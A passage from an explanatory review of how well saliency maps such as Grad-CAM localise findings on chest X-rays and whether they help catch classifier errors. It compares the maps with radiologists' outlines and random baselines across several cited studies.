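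This is good evidence against assuming that a larger network will have better-placed maps on tasks like these, but weaker evidence about scale in general. Cedro and Chlebus trained seven of the networks from scratch on collections of only 4,000 to 12,000 images, and the small networks classified about as well as the large ones, so the large networks had little advantage for their maps to reflect.

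As a baseline, a random ranking of the pixels has a rank accuracy equal to the region's share of the image, which averages 29.7% for pets and 1.4% for pneumothorax. The best gradient maps reached 36.7% on pets, only 1.2 times the random level, and 3.3% on pneumothorax, which is 2.4 times the random level. Cedro and Chlebus describe the pneumothorax scores as near zero and suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the outlines. They also mention the regions' small size as a possible reason, and the comparison with the random level supports that explanation for at least part of the result.

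Cedro and Chlebus's second measure has a similar problem. Grad-CAM's map has no negative values, so it can score at most 0.5. They give its baseline as 0, but a uniformly bright map would score half the region's share of the image, or 0.149 on pets. Grad-CAM's scores on pets ran from 0.155 to 0.225, so some of these maps scored hardly better than a uniform one would.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

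Chest X-rays are the best-studied clinical case because radiologists have outlined findings on several public collections. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) used a test set of 668 X-rays from Stanford. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings, and a separate group of three drew a second set, which shows how closely people agree. The study used an ensemble of 30 convolutional networks for each combination of saliency method and architecture.

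Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 did best of the seven methods tested, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (15.0 to 43.2%). The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM had a higher overlap than the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation, where it was 56.1% higher. Radiologists often disagree about where a finding ends, and their best average overlap was only 0.72, for enlarged hearts.

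Good classification did not guarantee good localisation. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network's area under the ROC curve was 0.969, which is the probability that it scores a random image with a device above a random image without one. But Grad-CAM's hit rate for these devices was 35.7%. Localisation was worse for small, elongated and irregular findings. Saporta and colleagues suggest that the coarse grid is the cause, since the software enlarges maps of 14 by 14 cells to images about 2,000 pixels wide.

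They acknowledge that the comparison cannot distinguish a bad map from a bad network. A faithful map of a network that relies on a confounder gets the same low score as a misleading map of a good network. In a DenseNet, global average pooling removes part of this ambiguity because it makes Grad-CAM exact at the last grid. However, cells in that grid can still respond to pixels well outside the highlighted block, so a map that misses the finding on an X-ray does not prove that the network ignored it.

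The average overlaps reported by Saporta and colleagues and by *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) are not comparable, although both used the same collection of X-rays. Saporta and colleagues averaged only over X-rays where the network had correctly detected the finding, while *MedicalPatchNet* also counted false alarms and missed findings.

Some findings are also easy to locate without looking at the image. Qiu compared each map's box with boxes of the same size that were shifted, placed at random or centred in the image. By a lenient measure, which requires only a tenth of the predicted box to lie on the finding, a fixed box succeeded on every enlarged heart, because the heart is always in about the same place. Of the seven other findings, CAM and Grad-CAM beat these controls on only two to four. Of the seven to ten findings tested on the Stanford images, depending on the scoring rule, the two methods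 beat the controls on two or three and radiologists did so on four to seven, which shows that the test can be passed.

The radiologists' result also depended on box size. By one measure, they beat the controls on seven of eight findings, but on only four when Qiu swapped which group served as the reference. One group's outlines covered a median of 68% of the area of the other's, although both groups had received the same instructions.

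### Whether a map helps someone catch a mistake

A map that misses the outline could still be useful if it looked different when the network was wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one US hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each on whether one X-ray showed one of 12 findings. Between 47% and 66% of the positive decisions were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

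On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. To look for errors, Chapagai and colleagues calculated the lift of each map with the whole chest as the region. The lift should be low if a network goes wrong because it relies on a label or the edge of the picture.

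For the DenseNet, they calculated the probability that a correct positive answer had a higher lift than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.48 at the original hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's confidence scored higher at all three sites, between 0.61 and 0.69. Adding lift to an error detector based on confidence changed the detector's score by +0.002, −0.009 and −0.023. For either network at any site, the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011.

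The loss in Hanoi arose because the relation between lift and errors had reversed. At the original hospital, maps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at a given level of confidence, so the detector treated high lift as a sign of error. In Hanoi, high lift went with somewhat fewer errors. Keeping only the more confident half of the positive answers there reduced the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest lift reduced it to 50.3%.

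Chapagai and colleagues point out that strong but mistaken evidence for a finding is usually also in the chest, so a plausible heatmap should not reassure anyone that the model's answer is right. The test is less conclusive about what a radiologist could learn from the map, because a map on the wrong lung has as high a lift as one on the correct lung, and a radiologist might notice the difference. Chapagai and colleagues did not study readers, but they cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

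That kind of experiment tests whether an explanation helps people, because it measures their decisions with and without it. The crowd judgments of HiResCAM and Grad-CAM do not test this, since the workers neither predicted nor corrected the network's answers. A useful study would show people new images and ask them what the network will answer, or whether its answer is right. It would compare people who see the real map with people who see no map or a map from another image. The last group matters because any heatmap could make people look more carefully or trust the network more.

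Such a study also has to fix the question that the map should answer. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from "Why dog?". A map that highlights fur texture may answer the second question well and the third badly. They propose measures for each. One of them takes a map of the evidence for a rival class over the predicted one, removes its brightest pixels step by step and averages

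P(predicted class) − P(rival class)

A high value means that removing the rival's evidence widened the gap. This tests whether the map suits the question, but it measures the network's behaviour rather than a person's understanding.

The case for continuing to use saliency maps is strongest when developers are studying the network itself. Saporta and colleagues advise against relying on heatmaps to validate individual clinical decisions, but note that developers have used them successfully to build and understand models. A developer can compare maps across thousands of images, as with the white squares planted in pictures of cars, and then test a suspicion by changing the images. Chapagai and colleagues also found one clinical use that may be worth pursuing. When they refitted the error detector with labelled cases from the new site, lift improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030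 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the DenseNet in Hanoi. They added this analysis after seeing the main results, and think a hospital would do better to use its labelled cases to adjust the network's thresholds and confidence scores.
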